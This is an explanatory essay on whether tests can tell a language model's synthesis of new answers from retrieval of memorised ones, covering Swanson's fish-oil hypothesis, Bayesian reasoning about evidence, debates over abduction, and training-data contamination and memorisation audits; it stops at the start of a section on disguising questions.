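# Can a test tell synthesis from retrieval when humans already know the answer?

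## Why a correct answer to a known question is weak evidence of synthesis

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text of its own. Developers and outside researchers test such models mainly on questions that people can already answer, drawn from exams, problem collections and published research. A model that answers correctly may have worked the answer out from other things it had learned, or it may have reproduced an answer from its training text. The two usually look alike. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, raises this problem for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare their models. Some of the rising scores may mean only that the models had trained on the test questions.

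*Retrieval* is reproducing or closely paraphrasing an answer that was in the training data or in a document the system could open. *Recall* is retrieval from what the model learned in training, with no document open. *Synthesis* is combining information from several sources or observations to reach an answer that no available source states. These terms describe how a system reached an answer, whether or not humans already knew it. A *discovery* is a correct result that no human knew before, and a *rediscovery* is a result that humans already know but that the system reached without access to it. The reasoning behind the two may be identical. *Leakage* is any route by which the answer, or a strong hint of it, reaches a system that was not supposed to have it, and it invalidates a supposed rediscovery.

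### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson's 1986 hypothesis about fish oil is an example of synthesis whose steps we can see. Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the idea that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional upset triggers attacks that reduce blood flow to the fingers. He reached this hypothesis by reading two sets of medical papers, without treating patients or running an experiment.

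Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe the structure with three letters. One literature establishes that a factor, A, changes a condition of the body, B. Another establishes that B influences the course of a disease, C. Anyone who read both could conclude that A might influence C, but if the two groups of researchers work apart, perhaps nobody will. In Swanson's case A was fish oil, particularly its constituent eicosapentaenoic acid, which can make blood less viscous. Researchers on Raynaud's disease, C, had separately reported abnormally viscous blood in their patients. Another link was platelet clumping, which fish oil reduces and the Raynaud's papers reported as raised.

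Neither literature was large. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reconstructs them by searching titles in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, through November 1985, when Swanson formed the hypothesis. The search returns 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil.

Swanson also had to make sure that nobody had already connected the two literatures. In a 1994 essay on Clarivate's site, Eugene Garfield, who founded the Institute for Scientific Information, divides the work into an exploratory half and an exclusionary half. In the first, Swanson noticed how often the Raynaud's papers concerned the state of the blood, looked for things that change it, and arrived at fish oil. In the second, he searched the Science Citation Index, which records which papers cite which, to check that the two literatures did not cite each other and that no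 other paper cited them together. Only then did he study both closely enough to judge whether the idea was medically defensible.

A small trial later supported part of the hypothesis. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College gave 32 Raynaud's patients daily capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), found that the median time patients in the fish-oil group withstood cold before an attack began rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which arises on its own, but not in those with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness.

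In a letter headed *Verification of Results*, Swanson (1989) took the early report of this trial as support for his main claim, that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. That is fair, but the trial tested whether the hypothesis was true, not how he reached it, and a lucky guess would also have passed. The evidence that Swanson synthesised the answer is that he published the argument link by link, and anyone could search the published record as of 1985 for an earlier statement of it. Someone testing a language model often has neither a trustworthy account of its steps nor a searchable copy of its training data.

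### New to the thinker, new to history, new to the record

Suppose someone today who has never heard of Swanson reads the same two literatures and has the same idea. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied the standard terms for this situation. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if it is also new in history. Today's reader has a P-creative idea, while Swanson's was, as far as anyone knows, both P-creative and H-creative. A conclusion that someone repeats after reading Swanson's paper is neither.

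Boden argues that P-creativity is what needs explaining, because H-creativity is a special case of it. She observes that computer models often aim at P-creativity alone, for instance when a program derives scientific generalisations that people first found centuries ago. This is a rediscovery in the sense used here, and it is good evidence of synthesis if the program did not already have the answer. An outsider can check this for a small program with hand-entered data by reading what the programmers put in. A language model's training text is too large for anyone to read, and the older a discovery is, the more often that text is likely to repeat it. Questions about old discoveries, which once suited tests of P-creativity, are therefore the ones a language model could most easily answer by recall.

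Swanson and Smalheiser use a sense of "new" that is not among Boden's two. They point out that nobody can know whether some doctor had already thought of the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, so they ask only whether anyone had published it. This standard is useful for language models too, since a model learns from records and has no access to ideas that people never wrote down, however many specialists hold them.

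But it is not always clear what the literature already contained, and Swanson's own case shows that this can affect whether a result counts as a discovery. Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, deny that the fish-oil hypothesis was much of a discovery. They show that medical papers had been recommending fish oil for circulatory disorders since the late 1970s, and that in 1984 Woodcock and others published *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*. That paper does not mention Raynaud's, but hospitals commonly list Raynaud's among the peripheral vascular diseases, so the remaining step is short. Kostoff and colleagues call the result "an incremental discovery at best". They had a rival method to promote, and they include fish oil among the roughly 130 potential discoveries for Raynaud's that they credit to it, which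 seems inconsistent with their criticism. Even so, the 1984 title is strong evidence for that criticism.

Synthesis comes in degrees. A system that had learned the 1984 paper and answered "fish oil" would still be giving an answer that no source states, so the answer would count as synthesis under the definition above. But the system would have needed only to know that Raynaud's belongs to a broader class of disease. Connecting a paper on blood chemistry to a paper on cold fingers, with no such paper to link them, takes a larger inference and is better evidence of ability. A tester who reports only that the exact answer was absent from the training data leaves out how close the data came to stating it.

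### Choosing one link among thousands

A tester's knowledge of the answer can also influence a test. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, tried to repeat Swanson's finding with computer-based searching and reported success. Kostoff and colleagues found the procedure objective up to the point where the researchers had to pick an intermediate topic. Blood viscosity ranked high among the frequent terms in the Raynaud's papers, but it was not first, and other topics were equally justified choices. In Kostoff and colleagues' view, nothing in the method would have led Gordon and Lindsay to viscosity if they had not already known Swanson's answer. Even after they chose viscosity, fish oil was one of many candidate treatments, whereas Swanson had singled it out.

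A later study, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, suggests how much depended on that choice. It started from Raynaud's and ranked every term that shared intermediate links with it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared links and 1,512th by a statistical measure of association. The paper also questions whether replicating Swanson is a sensible way to judge a system, since this assumes that his route to a relevant connection was the correct one.

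Pairing two topics is easy, so the hard part is picking a pair worth testing in a clinical trial. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of machine research, makes this point about large networks of scientific concepts, where enormous numbers of paths connect any two ideas and most of them mean nothing. Boden had said much the same about creativity by combination. A computer can produce endless new combinations, but it is hard to prune them until most of those left are interesting. If the tester does the pruning, by naming the intermediate topic or supplying exactly the two relevant piles of papers, a correct answer from the system is weaker evidence of synthesis, and one can calculate how much weaker.

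### What one correct answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a system can synthesise answers of the relevant kind, and $R$ the hypothesis that it can only retrieve them or guess. After a correct answer,

$$P(S \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(\text{correct} \mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{correct} \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

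In this example with invented numbers, we start with a 20% belief that a system can synthesise and an 80% belief that it cannot. We ask it which dietary supplement might help Raynaud's patients. We assume the answer is in its training data, as it very probably is for any current model, because Swanson's case has appeared in reviews of the field for decades. A system that can synthesise gets the question right 90% of the time. A system that can only retrieve gets it right 85% of the time, because the answer appears often in its training data. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer raises our belief that the system can synthesise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.68), or about 21%, an increase of only one percentage point.

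Now suppose that the answer is unavailable, for example because the training text stops in November 1985. (The proposed Einstein Test would withhold general relativity in the same way.) The question is now hard enough that even the capable system succeeds only half the time, while the retrieving system names fish oil by luck in 2% of attempts. After a correct answer, the probability that the system is the capable one is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.016), or 86%.

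| | Capable system succeeds | Retrieving system succeeds | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the training data | 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| Answer unavailable | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The strength of the evidence depends much more on the ratio between the two success rates than on the absolute score. The ratio is about 1.06 in the first row and 25 in the second, so a score of 90% on questions from the literature is far weaker evidence of synthesis than the 50% in the second row.

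Asking more questions of the first kind helps little. If each success multiplies the odds by 1.06, a tester needs 57 independent successes in a row to match one success on the unavailable question. The successes are not independent, because a good memory would explain all 57 as well as it explains the first.

The second row's result is sensitive to leaks and hints. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answer leaked into the training text, and that a leak restores the success rates of the first row. The retrieving system's overall success rate then rises from 2% to about 10%, and the belief after a correct answer falls from 86% to 57%. A hint from the tester has a similar effect. If the question offers five options, a guesser is right 20% of the time. A capable system that works out half the answers and guesses the rest is right 60% of the time, and a correct answer leaves the belief at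 43%.

The starting belief matters too, though good evidence soon outweighs it. Someone persuaded by the researcher Cole Wyeth's claim that language models have had no novel insight might start at 1%. One success on the unavailable question would raise that to 20%, and a second, independent success would raise it to 86%.

Even when everything goes well, the calculation can only show whether a system is able to synthesize an answer, and a system with that ability may not have used it on this question. If the system has memorized the fish oil answer, recalling it is the shortest route, whether or not the system could have synthesized it.

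### What a tester would like to have

A tester who hopes to credit a machine with a discovery wants an answer that can be scored, that the system cannot have seen, and that is new to the world. If the answer is new to the world, the system almost certainly hasn't seen it, though it may have seen a near neighbour like the 1984 paper. But a new answer is hard to score, because scoring normally requires an answer key, and someone has to know the answer to write the key.

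Swanson's hypothesis was new in 1986, and nobody could yet judge whether it was right. Two years later the Albany trial, which took 32 patients through 17 weeks of capsules and cold-water baths, made that possible, but by then the hypothesis was in print. It has since become the most common baseline for new literature-mining systems, according to *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines*. A language model can therefore learn the expected answer from its training data.

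One way around the conflict is to use a *verifier*, a procedure that can judge an answer without an answer key. Experiments and programs that check mathematical proofs are both verifiers. According to a RAND commentary, AI discoveries may come most easily in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a theorem that someone has stated precisely enough. But a verifier can only show that a result is correct, not that it is important. Chaining a few well-known facts into a correct new one is not very difficult, according to the same commentary, and researchers' views of which results are interesting depend partly on taste and fashion. A verifier also cannot show what a system missed. Kostoff and colleagues note that nobody knows how many discoveries a given literature contains, so it is impossible to calculate what share of them a method finds.

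Two of the three properties are enough to show synthesis: the answer can be scored, and the system had no access to it. A claim of discovery also requires the answer to be new to the world. Researchers have tried designs that sacrifice different properties.

| Design | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Auditing memory and disguising known questions | An unseen answer and a new one; the tester can only estimate how much memory helped |
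| Training a model on documents none of which states the answer | A new answer; the experimenters know it |
| Withholding a discovery that humans have made | A new answer, and an unseen one too if anything leaks |
| Inventing a world with its own laws | A result about the real world; the designer also knows the laws |
| Using results that a few people hold unpublished | A wholly new answer; secrecy has to protect the unseen one |
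| Setting open problems | An answer key; scoring depends on a verifier |
| Examining discoveries claimed after the event | Control over what the system saw; newness depends on a search of earlier literature |

AI developers have written the same distinction into their safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. A system might reach the first threshold through retrieval alone. The second concerns things that no document describes, so a high score on questions from the published literature is poor evidence that a system has or hasn't reached it. Forecasters of automated research also rely on the distinction because they assume systems that add to knowledge, but if they extrapolate from benchmark scores, they may be extrapolating recall. Attributing every success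 to memory would be a worse mistake for safety, because evaluators could then miss the ability to synthesize when it appears.

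## Arguments over whether the distinction can be tested at all

Every design in the table above assumes that a tester who controls what a system has seen can learn something about its reasoning from its answers. Some critics of this assumption argue that language models cannot make the kind of inference that matters, or have never made it. Others argue that synthesis and retrieval do not differ in kind, or that whatever follows from known facts is already known.

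### Explanations with no precedent in language

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that current language models, given the knowledge available to Einstein, could not have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity. Zahavy builds on a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist moves from sense experience to a set of axioms by an intuitive jump, since no logical path leads there. The scientist then deduces consequences from the axioms and checks them against experience.

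Zahavy describes these steps using three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that every bean in the bag is white can *deduce* that a handful from it is white. Someone who takes several handfuls and finds only white beans can conclude by *induction* that the whole bag is white. Someone who knows that the bag holds white beans and finds a few white beans on the table can guess by *abduction* that they came from the bag. Abduction proposes an explanation for an observation, and the explanation can be wrong.

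Zahavy grants that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that neither could have given Einstein the equivalence principle, the axiom that the local effects of gravity and of acceleration are the same. Induction needs data that disagree with the existing theory, and in 1907 there were hardly any. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have deduced the principle either, because it was a premise. Zahavy says Einstein reached it by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof or stand in an accelerating elevator, which a system that has only text cannot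 do.

He denies less than his title suggests. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms. He denies that they can invent a cause for which language has no template.

Zahavy also concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. By 1913 Einstein had seven such requirements, among them the equivalence principle and the condition that the theory reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak and motion slow. A tester who includes these in the question tests only deduction. A model that then produced the field equations, without access to any source that states them, would have synthesised them in the sense used here. That would be impressive, since Einstein and the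 mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static fields, and lost two years. But the result would not count against Zahavy, because the tester would have made the jump to the assumptions for the model.

### Replies to Zahavy

Several replies accept that abduction is necessary but deny that it requires a body. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) cite as a counterexample Max Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed units. Planck reached it through mathematics, without imagining any bodily sensation. Balani and Panda add that no dataset pointed him to it. That is doubtful, since Planck already had a radiation formula that fitted the measurements and was looking for a way to derive it, but the example still counts against the claim that abduction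 requires a body.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) focuses on one kind of abduction, the proposal that two structures from separate fields are the same object. It gives four conditions that a tester can score. The system must propose a correspondence that nobody supplied in the prompt, state it as an explicit mapping between named objects, and derive at least one consequence that others can verify. The checking must also come after the proposal. These conditions are useful, but as worded they exclude only correspondences supplied in the prompt, so a model that recalled one from a paper in its training data could meet all four.

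Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one component of the jump, which is giving up the most natural answer when the evidence excludes it. In each problem, a model sees part of a small mathematical structure and must supply the rest. In the simplest one, it sees an input set and an output set with one element each and must supply the hidden set between them. Without further conditions, the natural answer is a single element. The harder version limits the hidden set to three elements and requires an operation on it that moves at least one element, undoes itself when applied twice, and leaves the links to input and output unchanged. In the only structure that fits, one element stays in place and the other two swap.

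Across nine problems of this family, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models do not simply return their default answer. But the experimenters supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, and Zahavy's claim is about who comes up with the conditions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work.

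Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with much of Zahavy's description but explain it differently. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions or capabilities, such as a prediction of how a protein folds; new equations or laws, such as Kepler's; and new mathematical frameworks or principles, such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI contributions in the first two categories and none in the third. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which new ideas are worth working out, not to a lack of creativity, since new ideas are easy to generate in a large enough search space. The best physicists have a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing, but they rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from.

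An empty third category is weak evidence that models could never fill it. Very few human physicists have contributed to it, and nearly all of them would fail a test that required such a discovery. Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that the undiscovered theories are too complex or too hard to test for anyone to find soon. They suggest distinguishing the limits of AI systems from the difficulty of the physics by giving the systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, or by withholding a theory that humans already have. If systems succeed on these tests but still fail on real open questions, the difficulty of the physics may be part of the reason.

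Their example of a withheld theory comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has proposed training a system on text up to 1911 to see whether it finds general relativity. That cutoff makes it hard to test Zahavy's claim, because Einstein had the idea behind the equivalence principle in 1907 and had published it by 1911. Unless the experimenters also removed those papers, the training text would contain the axiom that Zahavy considers out of reach.

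### Whether models have ever had a novel insight

In February 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He accepted that they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, then asked readers for counterexamples, meaning insights that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and were not available anywhere else.

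Demski also had a second-hand anecdote. A chemist could not get one step of a chemical synthesis to work and found nothing useful online. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a modified setup, which fixed the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from the model's training data, but he could not find it even once he knew what to look for. This suggests that the model may have produced the idea itself, though a failed search does not prove that the idea was absent from the training data. Wyeth replied that models may suggest a great many ideas, and people pass on only the stories of those that worked.

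The most useful reply in the discussion was that we should ask how often models have insights, since a random-word generator would eventually produce one. Suppose each suggestion from a model has a 1% chance of being both new and correct. The chance of at least one success in 100 suggestions is 63%, and a person who reports only the success makes a poor guesser look like a discoverer. On this view, the question is whether a system can produce and recognise insights at least as often as human scientists do. To answer it, a tester has to record every attempt and who chose among them.

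The same point makes credit harder to assign. One commenter observed that mathematicians also come up with many half-formed ideas and reject most of them. If a model produces the ideas and a person filters them, both deserve some credit for the insight. People who give the human all the credit will see no progress until a model can also do the filtering, and then the change will seem sudden to them.

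Later results have made the claim of zero out of date. Wyeth said in the discussion that proving an open mathematical conjecture would count, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. Shalyt and colleagues cite two results from 2026 that nearly meet or meet this standard. An internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial equations. In physics, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how researchers, with help from GPT-5.2 Pro, found that a class of particle interactions long assumed to vanish is possible. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) treats Zahavy's limit as still open because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions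 from hypotheses that an AI system called Co-Scientist generated. These examples don't show how often AI systems succeed, because they leave out the failures.

### Whether all discovery is recombination

Some people see no difference in kind between a discovery and a rearrangement of things already known, and they have good historical examples. Swanson joined two existing literatures. Planck borrowed his way of counting energy units from Ludwig Boltzmann, whose statistical methods he had distrusted. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat, and used it to tell apart abstract systems in pure mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture combined techniques from two fields. If all discovery works this way, a model that combines known ideas is doing what scientists do, and the only questions are how many ideas it combines and how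 far apart they were.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, disagrees. His clearest case is Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Turing first had to see that a human clerk following a rulebook could become a mathematical object; he did not search a list of possible definitions of computation. Évariste Galois likewise attached a new kind of object to each equation, a group of permutations of its roots, to explain why some fifth-degree equations have solutions in radicals and others do not. AI systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have found new mathematical constructions, but people told them what type of construction to look for. Gangloff argues that a system that only recombines things of a fixed type cannot reach a new type, however long it runs. He infers that current models are limited in this way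 from the kind of results they have produced so far, and adds that nobody has proved it.

A defender of the recombination view can answer that Turing combined two familiar things, office work and formal logic. But the same answer could be given for any theory, because every theory is a new arrangement of old words. If that is enough to make it a recombination, the view excludes nothing. Testing would still be possible, because testers can measure differences of degree. They can report which parts of the answer were available, how closely any source had joined them, and how many other combinations the system could have chosen.

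The disagreement does matter for what a good score predicts. Gangloff thinks that skill at combining existing ideas does not carry over to inventing new kinds of objects. If he is right, a good score on even a perfect test of synthesis from known parts would be weak evidence that a model could do what Turing did.

### Whether a theorem is already contained in its axioms

Another argument is that deriving a theorem is a slow kind of retrieval. A valid deduction adds nothing to its premises, so a theorem is in some sense already in the axioms, and a model that has learned the axioms would already have the theorem.

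*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that Einstein applied his equations to the whole universe in 1917 and found that they did not allow a static universe filled with matter. He did not believe this result, so he added a term to make a static universe possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are receding. The equations Einstein had written down in 1915 already implied that the universe was expanding, whether or not he accepted it.

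But a consequence of what someone knows may take a lot of work to derive. The rules of arithmetic imply that 8051 = 83 × 97, but a person who knows the rules still has to find those factors. Someone who tries dividing by each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. Nobody has a practical method for factoring a product of two 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer, although the same rules imply its factors. Finding the factors of a number that nobody has factored cannot be retrieval, because no document contains them.

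How much work an inference takes also depends on how the problem is represented. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it at once as (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Central to Farmer's account of discovery is the idea that an inference may take a great deal of work in one representation and little in another, so finding the better representation can be most of the work.

A derivation can be correct without involving insight, as when a pocket calculator factors 8051. The derivability argument also does not apply to much of empirical science. The facts that Swanson connected did not imply that fish oil would help Raynaud's patients, and it took a trial to find out. The argument still matters in practice, because experimenters who delete a theorem from a model's training text have to decide how much of the material that implies it to delete as well.

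### What an output can show about the process behind it

An answer can rule out any process that could not have produced it. If no source available to the system stated the answer, a tester can conclude that the system did not retrieve it, without looking inside the model. The system could still have guessed correctly, which is why the earlier Bayesian calculation depended on how often a system without the ability would succeed.

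Related questions can rule out more than a single question can. Shi and colleagues paired their unusual problems with controls whose natural answer was correct. A system that ignored the conditions and always gave its default answer would pass every control and fail every unusual problem. The three commercial models passed almost all problems of both kinds, so they must have used the conditions. Shi and colleagues write that identifying how the models did so would take additional evidence.

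A test of outputs cannot distinguish two processes that lead to the same answers. Balani and Panda describe a reply to Zahavy based on Richard Feynman's later derivation of Einstein's field equations, which was largely deductive and started from special relativity and quantum theory. Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for, but his derivation shows that one cannot tell from the equations alone whether their author made a jump. Balani and Panda also report an argument by Luciano Floridi and co-authors that a model trained on a vast record of human explanations could produce a sound hypothesis without ever noticing that something needed explaining. If the hypothesis is new and correct, it is a discovery either way, but the process matters for predicting how the model will do on a problem where the human record is thin.

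When the answer was in the training data, a tester needs evidence from inside the model to know whether the model used it. A model that has learned Swanson's paper might still work out the fish-oil hypothesis from its parts, and its answer would read the same as a recalled one. Researchers would have to measure or alter the computation itself, for example by disabling the stored answer and seeing whether the model can still produce it. Asking the model how it reached the answer is a poor substitute. Gangloff reviews experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The model sometimes named the concept, but unreliably, and a follow-up study traced much of the apparent success to a general tendency to answer yes. Psychologists showed in the 1970s that people, too, confidently name false causes for their own behaviour.

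## Auditing memory and disguising known questions

Most testers cannot look inside a model or choose what it learns. If a question's answer has been published, the model may have been trained on it, so testers try to estimate how much memory could have helped. Some search the training text for the answer or probe the model for traces of it. Others remove the evidence or reword the question, then check whether the model still answers correctly.

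### Searching for the answer

The most direct audit is a search of the training text, which is possible for a few models such as OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public. A tester planning to ask such a model the fish-oil question would search first for Swanson's wording, then for any document that mentions both fish oil and Raynaud's, and then for closely related terms, such as "eicosapentaenoic acid" together with "peripheral vascular disease". Someone has to read the results, because a document can mention two things without connecting them. Even a careful search can miss a paraphrase, a translation, or the same theorem in a different notation.

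The value of a clean search depends on how many leaks it would have caught. In the earlier example, the belief that a system can synthesise was 86% after a correct answer, but a 10% chance of a leak cut it to 57%. If the tester finds nothing with a search that catches 70% of leaks and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a leak falls to about 3% and the belief rises to 73%. If the search catches 20%, because it looks for exact wording and most leaks are paraphrases, the belief rises only to 60%.

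The developers of most leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They entered the start of each question into a search engine and collected text from the top five results. They flagged a question if that text contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and also contained the correct answer word for word. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but they sampled only nine questions per subject, so this was six questions.

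Reddy M and Karmakar call their result a lower bound on web exposure. As an estimate of what a particular model learned, it could be too high or too low, since a page on the web today may never have entered that model's training text. They also estimate that contamination adds 5.4 percentage points to accuracy in science and technical subjects. They got that number by multiplying the accuracy, the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it doesn't measure how much better models do on flagged questions.

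### Hiding part of the question

A tester can also hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it, which requires no access to the training text. Reddy M and Karmakar did this in two ways with six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one task they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. Knowing the subject shouldn't reveal how an examiner worded a wrong answer. In the other task they removed one long word from the question.

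On average, the models restored 14.2% of the wrong options exactly and matched at least half the words in 45.8%. They restored 47.4% of the missing words. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as contaminated if a model passed either task. The average contamination rate was 72.5%, and they concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

This conclusion is too strong. The baseline for the missing word, about 0.002%, is the success rate of picking words from the vocabulary at random, but a competent reader can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the other three are spring, summer and autumn, the fourth is winter. The exact restorations of wrong options are better evidence of memory, especially where the option is long and arbitrary, but we would need to know how often the same models restore options in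 questions written after their training.

DeepSeek-R1 restored nothing exactly in either task, yet it had the highest rate of rough matches, 76.6%. In a separate test on ordinary MMLU questions it scored 29%, barely better than guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar infer that it stored the ideas of the questions without their wording. A scoring fault seems at least as likely to me, because this model writes out long reasoning before it answers. A program that compared all of that text with a short missing option would find many shared words but no exact match.

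### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, show why a test for memorisation needs a baseline. They start with a deliberately flawed test, in which they ask a model to repeat a passage they give it from its training text. The model succeeds, but it does equally well with a passage it has never seen, so its success is no evidence of memory. To claim that a model memorised something, a tester has to show that the model does better on training text than on comparable text from outside the training data.

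Their test gives each passage a score, the probability that the model continues its opening with exactly the words that follow. The tester computes the same score for $N$ comparable passages that the model cannot have seen, and then calculates for the passage in question, $s$,

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If $p(s)$ is no greater than a level chosen in advance, say 1%, the tester concludes that the model memorised the passage. With 99 unseen passages, $s$ has to outscore all of them to meet the 1% level. The false alarm rate is 1%, because an unseen passage drawn in the same way would rank first among the 100 that often.

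Cooper and colleagues applied the idea to OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model saw 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50 exactly.

| Length to reproduce | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from later passages |
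|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced unseen text about 24% as often as text from its training data. An experimenter who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% match rate to memory, although predictable wording could account for roughly a quarter of it. The comparison doesn't identify which matches those are. At 50 tokens, chance matches almost vanish, and the one apparent match among the supposedly unseen passages turned out to be in the training data. Short matches are therefore poor evidence of memorisation but long ones are good evidence, so critics shouldn't dismiss all such evidence just because models can produce text they weren't trained on.

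A failed test shows much less, since a model that doesn't produce a text after a few requests may still have learned it. Cooper and colleagues scored *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author as the comparison. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but it could be relied on to produce only 12.3% within 100,000 attempts.

Choosing unseen text is also difficult. A new document may repeat old material. One of the later novels, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and Cooper and colleagues had to remove such passages. Some texts, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, have no close match because their author is dead. Famous discoveries present the same problem, since general relativity, for example, has no unpublished counterpart. The test also covers only wording, and a model can have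 learned that fish oil may help Raynaud's patients without being able to continue any sentence of Swanson's paper.

### Running the system without the data

A tester can check whether a model knows an answer in any wording by asking the question without the evidence. If the model gives the same answer, the evidence was not needed. This no-evidence baseline suits studies that credit a system with finding something in a dataset. The cold-recall audit in SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of scientific laws, applies the same principle.

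Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, used the baseline to check their own system. They gave Claude Opus a searchable collection of 69 texts, about five million words, and told it to investigate English intensifiers such as "very" and "really". The model proposed hypotheses, searched the texts and revised its ideas over five rounds. For the baseline, they then gave the same model much the same instruction without the texts.

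The model without the texts produced six sound hypotheses, and the model with them produced five. Without the texts, the model still ranked the intensifiers correctly by frequency, predicted how their use had changed over time, and noted that "utterly" tends to accompany negative words. Yu and colleagues conclude that the hypotheses came mostly from training. The quantities did not, since only the model with the texts could report that "really" occurs 352 times per million words in drama and 17 times in poetry, or that 80% of the adjectives following "utterly" are negative or denote an absence.

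Yu and colleagues give more weight to one hypothesis, that intensifiers vary with the formality of a text, because the model proposed it after seeing the figures for "really". But the model without the texts had also predicted that informal writing would use such words more. The data added only the size of the difference. Counting words is useful, but a search program can do it, so the numbers are evidence that the system used its data, but not that it synthesised anything.

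The best candidate for synthesis is a scheme that sorts intensifiers by three ways their meanings changed. The model without the texts didn't produce it. However, linguists had already described each of the three ways, and when Yu and colleagues repeated the full study, one of three runs merged two of them. Yu and colleagues describe only one answer from the model without the texts, so it may have left out the scheme partly by chance.

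More baseline runs would settle that, but they wouldn't rule out the possibility that the data reminds the model of something it learned in training. A model that fails to mention a published finding when asked without the data may recall it on seeing the pattern there, and its answer would then be wrongly attributed to the data. Yu and colleagues suggest planting artificial patterns in the texts, which would rule this out. They also suggest checking whether different models reach the same findings, but that is a weaker test, since models that learned from much the same literature could agree by recalling it.

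### Disguising the question

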